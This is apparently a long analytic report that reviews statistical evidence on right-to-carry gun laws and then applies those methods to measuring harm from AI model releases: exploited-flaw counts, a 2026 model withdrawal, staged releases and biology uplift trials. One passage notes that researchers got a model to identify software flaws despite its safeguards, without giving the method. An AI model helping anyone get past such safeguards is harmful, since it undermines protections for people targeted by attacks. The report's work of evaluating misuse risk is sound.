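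1. **List the candidates.** They allowed the nine states that had no right-to-carry law by 2014 and five that adopted one at least ten years after Texas.
2. **Find the weights.** A computer program searched for the mix whose crime rate best matched that of Texas from 1977 to 1995. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 100%. The best mix was 57.7% California, 32.6% Wisconsin and 9.7% Nebraska.
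3. **Check the match.** The mix followed the rises and falls in Texas closely. If it had not, there would have been little reason to trust it for later years.
4. **Follow the mix forward.** With the weights fixed, violent crime in synthetic Texas fell from 622.3 per 100,000 people in 1996 to 429.6 in 2006, a drop of 31.0%. In the real Texas it fell from 644.4 to 517.3, a drop of 19.7%.
5. **Calculate the gap.** By 2006 the real rate was 20.4% above the synthetic one. It had already been 3.55% above in 1996, so they subtracted that and estimated the law's effect as a 16.9% rise.

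People in Texas could see only that crime had fallen. A district attorney who had opposed the state's gun-carrying law changed his mind after it passed, and Lott quoted him as evidence in its favour.

An estimate for one state can easily be wrong because many things besides the law affect crime over ten years, so Donohue and colleagues averaged their estimates across states, giving larger states more weight. They found no effect in the first year, a rise of 7% after five years and a rise of 14.3% after ten. The median state had a rise of 12.3%. Different versions of the ten-year average fell between 13% and 15%. They could not establish any effect on murder, either with this method or with their preferred equation.

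Some of the matches were poor. Few states have ever had as little violent crime as Maine, whose rate was already 38% below that of its synthetic version when its law took effect. Leaving out the five worst matches, including Maine, lowered the average only to 13.7%.

They also checked whether the method finds effects where there are none. They ran the whole procedure 500 times, each time giving states random adoption dates. Only 3.2% of these runs produced an average ten-year effect as large as the one estimated for the real laws.

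### Moody and Marvell's objections

Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell disputed both parts of this work. In *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, they reported that the equation yields a rise in violent crime only if large states count for more than small ones. Without population weights, they found no significant effect.

Weighting states by population changes what the estimate measures as well as its precision. Suppose a law raises crime by 15% in one state of 30 million people and has no effect in nine states of 2 million each. The weighted average is a rise of 9.4% (15 × 30 ÷ 48), which is the effect for the average resident, while the unweighted average is 1.5%, the effect in the average state. Both are correct, but the weighted average is a poor guide for someone deciding about a small rural state. Weighting also gives a few large states, such as Texas and California, much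 more influence over the result, so a change in crime there that is unrelated to the law distorts the estimate more.

Moody and Marvell also objected that a synthetic control doesn't adjust for any of the major causes of crime after the law takes effect. If crime in California had fallen after 1996 for reasons specific to that state, synthetic Texas would have shown more than half of that drop, and the resulting gap would have been counted as an effect of the Texas law. Averaging over 33 states reduces such errors if they are unrelated. But every synthetic control was drawn from the same pool of nine states without a law, so an unusual development in a large one could distort many of the estimates at once.

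Donohue and colleagues found a clear rise in crime in 23 of 31 states after they changed their gun-carrying laws. When Moody and Marvell ran the synthetic control model themselves, they found that crime fell in more states than it rose in, and they found no significant overall effect.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber replied in the same journal that the laws do increase violent crime and that their critics had "missed the target". Their earlier results answer part of the criticism. Their synthetic control estimate, a 12.3% rise in the median state, gives no extra weight to large states, so it does not depend on population weights even if the equation's result does. They also got similar results when they used Lott and Mustard's controls to build the synthetic states, but this is a weak test because they matched each state's crime rate in every year before adoption, which probably left the other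 controls with little effect. The objection about events after adoption is harder to answer because it requires examining what else happened in the comparison states.

### Large cities, stolen guns and the police

Evidence about how a law changes crime can help show whether it changes crime at all. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022) used data on 217 cities from 1979 to 2019 in *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* They estimated that right-to-carry laws raised violent crime by 20% in the 65 cities with average populations above 250,000. In the smallest quarter of the cities, with populations of about 100,000 to 126,000, the estimate was 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

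This pattern could explain much of the disagreement over population weights. If the laws mainly affect big cities, giving each state equal weight will produce a smaller estimate. The pattern doesn't rule out a confounder, though, because crack and changes in policing also affected big cities most. The cities that never came under such a law had 15.4 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 1979, compared with 9.7 in the cities that later did, so they too had more room for crime to fall.

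Donohue, Cai and colleagues looked for two effects that don't require permit holders to commit any crimes. One is gun theft, often from parked cars. The value of stolen guns rose by about 50% in the large cities after the laws took effect. The other is weaker policing. Officers may have to spend time on permits, stolen guns and accidental shootings, and may avoid stopping people who could be armed. The clearance rate, the share of violent crimes that police solve, fell by about 9%. Police might solve a smaller share when there is more crime, so the researchers also controlled for the previous year's crime. The fall was then 8%, on the edge of statistical significance.

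They then estimated how much of the extra violence these two changes explain. Across 39 cities, each 1% fall in the clearance rate went with 0.12% more violent crime, and each 1% rise in gun theft with 0.09% more. On the logarithmic scale they used, the laws changed clearance by −9.2, gun theft by 40.3 and violent crime by 18.5, so the share explained is

(0.12 × 9.2 + 0.09 × 40.3) ÷ 18.5 ≈ 26%.

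Neither 0.12 nor 0.09 is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this share is very uncertain. Using figures from other research on policing, Donohue, Cai and colleagues estimated the share at between 30% and 64%. NCJA's *Study Finds Right to Carry Laws Lead to Higher Gun Crime* reports that an earlier version of their study, covering 47 cities, attributed about two-thirds of the increase to the same two causes. The laws plausibly lead to more stolen guns and fewer solved crimes, but nobody yet knows how much of the violence these effects account for.

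Robbery usually happens outside the home, so armed victims should deter it more than any other crime. Donohue, Cai and colleagues report that robberies increased substantially in the city data. The laws may still have deterred some criminals, but if so, other effects of the laws outweighed that deterrence.

### When earlier adopters serve as the comparison

States adopted these laws over several decades. Researchers long saw this as an advantage, but it also creates a bias that few recognised until recently. The usual equation compares late adopters both with states that have no law and with states that adopted one years earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, crime in the earlier adopters is still changing because of their own laws, which makes them a poor comparison.

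Suppose crime would stay at 100 in two states without the law, and the law adds two points for each year it is in force. One state adopts it in 2000 and the other in 2005.

| | 2005 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopted in 2005 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| State that adopted in 2000 | 110 | 120 | +10 |
| Estimated effect of the 2005 law | | | 0 |

The 2005 law raised crime by ten points, but the comparison shows no effect. Other patterns of growth can even reverse the sign of the estimate. A full analysis averages many sound and unsound comparisons, so the bias is hard to see in the final figure.

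Newer methods leave out the unsound comparisons. When Donohue, Cai and colleagues re-estimated their results with one of these methods, the rise in violent crime in large cities changed only from 20% to 19%. The synthetic controls for the 33 states also largely avoid such comparisons, because a state could serve as a comparison only if it adopted no law for at least ten years after the state under study. The equation that produced the 9.0% estimate does not exclude them. If the effect grows from zero to 14% over ten years, as the synthetic controls suggest, that estimate is probably too low.

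### A 2026 study of permitless carry

Susan Parker of Northwestern University used a similar safeguard in *Jumping the Gun* (2026), which examines permitless-carry laws. Eleven states adopted them between 2015 and 2019. Parker used a stacked event study, which makes a separate comparison for each group of adopting states and then combines them. In her summary for the Rockefeller Institute, she reports that violent crime rose by about 7% in the year after adoption and assaults with firearms by about 12%. Assaults without firearms did not change significantly, and she found no effect on property crime.

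This pattern makes a confounder less likely, because a worsening economy or a general reduction in policing would probably have affected thefts and fist fights as well. Donohue, Aneja and Weber's equation gives weaker evidence against a confounder, since it estimates that property crime rose by 6.5%. Distracted police might explain that rise, but so might some other difference between the states.

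Firearm assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect, perhaps because some owners started carrying early. A researcher who used those months as the "before" period would set the baseline too high and underestimate the laws' effect. The early rise would also look just like a failure of parallel trends.

Parker's results cover only the first year after adoption and mostly rural states. Texas, Florida and Ohio dropped their permit requirements later, and the effect there may differ. Her estimates also can't be averaged with those for right-to-carry laws, which measure the effect of a different legal change.

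### Why most researchers now find an increase

In 2023, RAND gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase firearm violence. Earlier editions of its review had rated the evidence for a rise in violent crime "limited". According to a summary on the website We Are The Mighty, RAND found supportive evidence that the laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime, and moderate evidence that they increase assaults. When RAND announced its final scheduled edition in January 2026, it highlighted a strengthened finding on laws that require a permit to buy a gun and mentioned no change for carry laws.

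A supportive rating means that several strong studies point in the same direction, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. The studies also aren't fully independent, since many rely on the same FBI crime figures and on the same small group of states that never adopted a law.

The change since 2004 came from both new data and new methods. Lott and Mustard studied ten adoptions, all by 1992 and most of them recent at the time, while Donohue, Aneja and Weber followed 33 for at least seven years each. The longer series also cover the whole rise and fall of the crack epidemic, so researchers no longer have to rely on years when it was only pushing crime up or only pushing it down. They can also exclude the epidemic, and Donohue, Aneja and Weber found further signs of an increase when they looked only at the eleven states that adopted between 2000 and 2014. Synthetic controls and the newer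 methods for staggered adoption rest on different assumptions from the old equation, so it is harder to attribute the result to any single modelling choice.

### What remains disputed

Moody and Marvell used much the same data and methods as their opponents but found no significant effect from these laws. Still, the evidence that the laws increase violent crime is much stronger than the evidence that they decrease it. Data covering more years no longer show a significant benefit, even with Lott and Mustard's own controls.

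The size of the effect is less certain. Estimates of 9%, 14% and 20% refer to different places and lengths of time, and small cities and rural states may see little change. The effect on murder is also uncertain. RAND rates the evidence of an increase in homicide as supportive, but Donohue, Aneja and Weber found no significant increase in murder with either their preferred equation or synthetic controls. They found a significant increase only when they used Lott and Mustard's controls, which fail the test for parallel trends. Researchers also disagree about timing. Donohue, Aneja and Weber found that the effect on violent crime grows for ten years. Terry Schell and colleagues, using a different statistical approach, found a 99% probability that firearm homicides rose in the first year after adoption, but suggested that the effect then weakens.

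The Supreme Court's 2022 decision imposed looser gun-carrying laws on states that had not chosen them. That removes one common worry, that states loosen their laws when crime is already changing. But the decision affected the remaining restrictive states at the same time, leaving few or none for comparison. Researchers will mostly have to compare these states with others that loosened their laws years ago, where the effects of those changes may still be growing.

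## Looking for comparable evidence in past model releases

An open-weight release reaches every country at once, so researchers have no comparison group like the states that kept their old carry laws. In the equation used to study those laws, the *year* term absorbs any change that happens everywhere at once, so it would also absorb the effect of a release.

### Why comparing countries fails

A few countries might block a model, but comparing them with countries that did not could greatly underestimate the effect of its release, because online attackers don't need to be in the same country as their victims. Suppose a release leads criminals in every country but one, which successfully blocks the model, to launch 20% more attacks. If 95% of the attacks on that country's organisations come from abroad, those organisations will suffer 0.95 × 20% = 19% more attacks, while organisations elsewhere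 will suffer about 20% more. The comparison would suggest that the release raised attacks by one percentage point, when it raised them by about 20%. Carry-law studies have much less of this problem because, although guns cross state lines, a robber has to be where the victim is.

Releases also come close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Anthropic released the closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew them on 12 June under a government order. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 17 June. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that another open model, Kimi 2.7 Code, came out at about the same time. A researcher with monthly attack figures could estimate only the combined effect of these events. Daily figures would help only if a model changed the number of attacks within days, and many organisations need months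 to adopt a model. Closed models also keep improving between open releases, so a rise in attacks after an open release may be due to a closed model.

Finally, attackers and defenders both prepare before a release. In June, security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and Project Glasswing's partners began repairing their software before comparable models were on general sale. If defenders strengthen their systems in the months before a release, those months are no longer a clean baseline for measuring its effect. Evaluating permitless-carry laws involved the same difficulty, because firearm assaults rose before the laws took effect.

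### A count that doubles without a release

The natural outcome to track is the number of software flaws that attackers exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two totals for flaws added to the CVE catalogue in 2026. VulnCheck's count reached 100,222 on 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

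A steady share sounds reassuring, but it is a share of a much larger total. With CVE.ICU's figures,

2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited flaws

2026 to mid-November: 0.014 × 97,664 ≈ 1,370 exploited flaws.

That is about twice as many, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

The total has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation. But purely administrative growth would have lowered the exploited share, which held steady, so exploitation probably increased too. The size of the increase depends heavily on the source. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, shows 674 for the same eight months, but it dates each flaw by when a catalogue listed it, which may be long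 after the first attack.

Newer flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found recorded exploitation for 921 of 25,159 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018, or 3.7%. The difference from 1.4% may be due partly to the age of the flaws and partly to what counts as evidence. In the data behind *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), evidence of exploitation appears a median of 298 days after disclosure. The security company Rapid7, by contrast, reports that 71% of exploitation starts within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If the longer delay is typical, evidence of exploitation for many of the flaws published in 2026 will not appear until 2027.

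The way a dataset labels its records can greatly change how many attacks it appears to show. An early version of the data for *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* treated 2,225 entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, as records of real attacks. Relabelling those entries as demonstrations cut the number of flaws counted as exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. An analyst who switched from the early version to the relabelled one in the month of a model release would see a large drop in such attacks that had nothing to do with the model.

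Even a perfectly measured doubling would not show how much open models contributed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in recorded flaws to AI-assisted searching, but this includes searches that used closed models and searches by defenders as well as attackers. A count of exploited flaws also does not show how many organisations attackers broke into, since they may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

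Defenders' patches may also have raised the number of exploited flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available, and an n-day is one they exploit afterwards. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's count of exploited flaws rose from a monthly average of 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 extra flaws, or 60%. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to find flaws by comparing patched and unpatched versions of programs. If so, some of the extra exploitation resulted from defenders' patches, possibly made with the help of closed models.

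Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. The 1% is a share of the flaws publicly credited to AI. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw and then exploits it has no reason to claim credit, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers' use of AI.

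### How large an effect would have to be

An interrupted time series tests whether one count jumped or changed slope at the release. It needs no comparison group, but it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the release and that nothing else changed the count at the same moment.

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that major organisations published about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI links the jump to the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving to defenders. GLM-5.2 also came out in June, so a researcher looking for its effect in these figures could be badly misled.

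Even in a quiet month, chance variation can hide a real effect. A rough formula for the smallest effect that a before-and-after comparison can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(*v* ÷ *n*₀ + *v* ÷ *n*₁),

where *v* is the variance of the monthly count, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of months before and after the release. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If exploited flaws turn up independently of each other, the variance equals the average. With Google's average of 18 a month, eight months before the release and six months after, the result is

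2.8 × √(18 ÷ 8 + 18 ÷ 6) ≈ 6.4 flaws a month.

The release would have to raise or lower exploitation by at least 36% for the effect to show up reliably. In practice, exploited flaws come in clusters, because one research team or one careless vendor can account for several. The table therefore also shows the result if the variance is three times the average.

| Monthly series | Average | Detectable change, independent flaws | Detectable change, clustered flaws |
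|---|---|---|---|
| Google's count of exploited flaws | 18 | 6.4 (36%) | 11.1 (62%) |
| Listings on Zero Day Clock | 84 | 13.9 (16%) | 24.0 (29%) |

The larger series is less noisy, but changes in the catalogues affect it more. Both calculations assume a flat trend, although Google's average rose by about 70% in a year. Estimating that trend would make the smallest detectable effect even larger.

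One open model among many might plausibly change exploitation by 5%. Detecting a change that small in Google's series would require about 29 years of data on each side of the release, even without clustering. A study that covers only a few months and finds no effect is therefore almost no evidence that a release was harmless, or that it was useless to defenders. Google's figures can also change later because investigators keep discovering old attacks, as Google Threat Intelligence Group notes in its review of zero-days in 2025.

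### Comparing software by exposure

Panel methods can still work if they compare things that a model affects to different degrees. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) applies a synthetic control to academic fields instead of states, matching mathematics to a mix of other fields up to December 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics produced 47,127 papers, 11.9% more than the 42,113 in the synthetic version. In each of the previous four years, the gap was at most 2% in either direction. A placebo test, which looks for equally large gaps where there should be none, gave a probability of 1 in 15.

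This is reasonably good evidence that something unusual happened to mathematics in 2026. But it doesn't separate the effect of one model from the effect of AI as a whole, or of anything else peculiar to mathematics that year. AI probably increased output in the comparison fields too, in which case the gap underestimates AI's effect on mathematics.

A similar study of attacks could compare software in which open models are good at finding flaws with software in which they are bad at it. For example, a model can examine programs with public source code more easily than a medical device's code. The design assumes that exploitation of both kinds would have changed by the same amount without the release, and that attackers don't move from one kind to the other. If a release led attackers to exploit ten fewer flaws in medical devices and ten more in public code, the comparison would show a difference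 of 20 even though the total stayed the same.

The parallel trends assumption looks doubtful here. In Zero Day Clock's data, which begin in 2021, exploited flaws in web publishing software and plugins rose from 6.1 to 25.8 a month, while those in operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3. Attacks are also easier to detect on some products than on others. Honeypots, decoy machines that researchers run to record attempted attacks, have recorded attempts to exploit 45% of the listed exploited flaws in network devices, but only 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple products. An increase in attacks that would be obvious on routers could therefore go unnoticed on phones.

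### Using a staged release

When a developer gives a model to some organisations before others, those still waiting can serve as the comparison. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses Project Glasswing in this way, comparing groups of firms. It avoids the problem of age by giving every flaw the same amount of time. If *P* is the date on which a flaw was published and *E* the date of the first public evidence of exploitation, the flaw counts as exploited if *E* ≤ *P* + *h*, where *h* is a fixed number of days. Exploitation on or before the publication date counts as a zero-day, and later exploitation within the window as an n-day. (Google instead draws the line at the release of a patch, so a flaw that is public but unpatched can fall into different categories in the two sources.)

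Separating zero-day from n-day attacks matters because early access could push them in opposite directions. A partner that finds its own flaws first should suffer fewer zero-day attacks. But it will also publish more patches, which attackers can study, so n-day attacks on customers who update slowly may rise.

Comparing early and late recipients assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and that the early group's access doesn't affect the late group. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners because their software was important, which also makes it attractive to attackers, so the first assumption may not hold. The second fails when partners fix a widely used program, because firms without early access benefit too and the comparison then understates the protection. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could solve the selection problem by randomizing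 the order in which they get access.

Staged releases have another limitation that better statistics can't fix. Developers give early access to defenders, so the comparison can show how much harm a model prevents but not how much it causes once attackers have it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When people suddenly lose access to a model, what changes afterward could reveal the effect the model was having. The US order of June 2026, which cyber defenders protested, looks at first like an ideal case. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut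 off every customer's access to both models, while its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the same dates for the order and its end. The timing had no obvious connection to the number of attacks, as a natural experiment requires.

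A researcher can't isolate the models' effect on attacks from those 18 days, because users had close substitutes and other things changed in that time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, so anyone who lost Fable 5 could still do that particular work. GLM-5.2 also came out in the middle of the interruption.

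*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tried to measure the substitution using traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Between the weeks of 9 June and 23 June, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took the customers Anthropic lost because of the ban. But Google, which was not affected by any order, also saw its share fall over the same two weeks, from 8.7% to 7.3%. That is a relative loss of 16%, compared with 15% for Anthropic. The arrival of a cheap, capable open model could explain both losses, even without the ban.

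The interruption was also too short to show a clear effect on exploitation. At Google's rate of 18 exploited flaws a month, we would expect about 11 in 18 days, with normal variation from 5 to 17. If the loss of access had halved exploitation, the expected number would have been 5, which is within that range. Most customers had also used the models for only three days before the ban, and Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter that blocked more legitimate requests, so the periods before and after the ban are not directly comparable.

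A more promising comparison is between the American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June and the foreign Glasswing partners that had to wait longer. If both groups had been repairing flaws at a similar pace, a difference while the foreign partners were still waiting could show how much the model helped defenders. This evidence would still concern access to a closed model, and an open release could never produce it because nobody can withdraw open weights.

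Attack figures from such an episode are hard to interpret, even when plentiful. Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter, argues that attackers who lose access to a closed model move to an open one, where no provider can watch them. If so, attacks would not fall, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had not helped the attackers.

Police takedowns of criminal services have the advantage of cutting off only attackers, often for longer. Uren describes three takedowns. The Bumblebee malware service, disrupted in May 2024, was back by October, while SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. But criminals switch suppliers here too. The password-stealing program Rhadamanthys gained customers when police shut down its competitors, until police shut it down too in November 2025. A fall in attacks after a takedown therefore measures how much more one service helps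 attackers than the next best one would, not the effect of the whole trade.

### Studies of published flaws and exploit code

Published details of software flaws, and the code that exploits them, resemble model weights more closely than guns do. People can copy them for free, and no one can recall them. Defenders use them to test their own systems, and attackers use them to break in. Thousands have been published separately, so researchers can compare flaws with each other instead of comparing countries.

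*The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compares attacks on software flaws after full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the details for everyone, with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The later journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), models attackers as a population that gradually adopts each flaw, much as economists model the spread of a new product.

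This is the closest evidence to a measured effect of open release, and it suggests harm. It assumes that attackers would otherwise have targeted the two sets of flaws at the same rate. That could be wrong if, for instance, finders publish in full mainly when a vendor has ignored them, because those flaws would stay unpatched for longer anyway. The result also covers only harm. Supporters of full disclosure argue that publicity forces vendors to fix flaws sooner, and a count of attacks on published flaws does not include attacks on flaws that vendors fixed under that pressure.

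Speeding up attacks does not necessarily increase their number. If attackers start using a flaw 30 days earlier, the additional victims are the organisations that would have installed the patch during those 30 days. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model when an open equivalent would soon have appeared anyway.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how quickly attacks can follow disclosure. Greig reports that an AI agent from the security firm Hacktron AI found the flaw (CVE-2026-1731). Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Although the discovery was defensive, these attacks would count as harm caused by the search unless attackers would have found the flaw themselves. In that case, the search may have protected everyone who patched in the first few days.

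Public exploit code is a weaker sign of real attacks than its reputation suggests. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites research by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci that found the presence of code in Exploit-DB to be a poor indicator of real attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* likewise notes that attackers never use many of the flaws with public code, and that many attacks use unpublished code. In the data for *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, the median time from disclosure to the first public demonstration is 610 days, about twice the median for evidence of exploitation. These medians cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that attackers often don't wait for published code.

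Counting exploit code has also become harder. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public demonstrations and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87% of their total for 2025. Much of the new material is AI-generated. Fake exploits now regularly follow the announcement of a prominent flaw, and VulnCheck rejects entries most often because they contain no exploit code. A researcher who counted entries without testing them would mistake this growth for a surge in attackers' abilities.

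None of these results gives a number that an analyst could apply directly to model weights. Exploit code works against one flaw and becomes useless against everyone who installs the patch, whereas anyone running a model can go on to use it to search for the next flaw.

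## Running controlled trials of what a model adds

AI researchers can recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half of them access to a model and set everyone the same task. Assigning guns at random would be unethical, so firearm researchers have to compare people who chose to carry a gun with people who did not, or states that chose different laws.

Robbery victims who used a gun may have differed in other ways from those who did not. If researchers assign access to a model at random, the two groups can differ in skill or motivation only by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Researchers also need few statistical controls, which leaves less room for disputes like those that divided the carry-law studies.

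A controlled trial measures uplift, the difference a model makes to people who have access to it. It can't randomise a release, because anyone can download published weights. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because it implies an improvement and doesn't specify what researchers compared. Uplift can be zero, or negative if a model wastes people's time.

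### Choices that shape the result

Researchers running a trial of novices must first define who counts as a novice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon. Participants in the biology part had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a major or minor in the subject. Their results may not hold for professionals, who ask better questions and notice wrong answers more quickly.

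The control group usually has internet access but no AI, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of AI as a whole, not the marginal risk of an open release. If capable open models already exist, the control group should have the best of them.

The task in a trial can be too easy or too hard to show what a model adds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because an easy one leaves no room for improvement. But if almost nobody can complete it with a model either, the trial reveals little. The paper also suggests dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

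Researchers then choose an endpoint, the outcome used to compare the groups. Completing a whole task is closest to what a real attacker needs, but few novices manage it. Intermediate steps give more data but are less closely tied to harm. Researchers should register the main endpoint before seeing any results, since otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report the most striking one.

A longer trial gives participants time to learn how to use a model and to recover from mistakes. It also costs more, and developers may replace the model before the trial ends.

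### 153 novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran an eight-week trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus.

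The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks.

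| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models made no significant difference to the main endpoint. The gap in the first core task was close to significant, and it became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%). Excluding people who stopped coming can undo the random assignment, because having a model may affect who gives up. The two groups lost 12 and 13 people, so any distortion is probably small.

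Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A separate analysis used only the furthest point each person reached in a task, and estimated the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

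### Why "no significant effect" leaves room for a doubling

The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the models. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

0.052 − 0.066 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ −0.014 ± 0.075,

or from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. At the upper end, almost 13% of novices would finish with a model, nearly twice the 6.6% who finished without one. This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better, gives a range from 10 points lower to 7 points higher, and the upper end is then slightly more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues give the interval as a ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

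The trial was too small for the completion rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each group would have given 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting that difference if it was real. At the rate they found in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss a real effect of that size almost two times in three.

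The number of people needed in each group for 80% power is about

7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used earlier for monthly attack counts. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

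The trial did rule out the large effect that specialists and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of the model group, or about 21 people, would finish, but four did.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. By their estimate, a model multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a reasonable best guess, but it applies to one task rather than the whole sequence, and they chose the method after the trial.

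### Larger effects at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices who answered difficult biology questions or did design work on a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

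The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The two measures are similar when correct answers are rare but diverge as they become more common. If the control group's accuracy had been 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, or 1.6 times.

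Only part of this study was a randomised trial. The 47 people with programming experience were randomly assigned to work with or without models, while ten others alternated between the two. The effect is too large for incomplete randomisation to explain all of it. On one test of practical knowledge about pathogens, accuracy was 41% with models and 10% without, compared with 31% for specialists using only the internet.

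In one of the eight sets of tasks, the models did not help. Novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that set, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where a model helps most, finding the right source.

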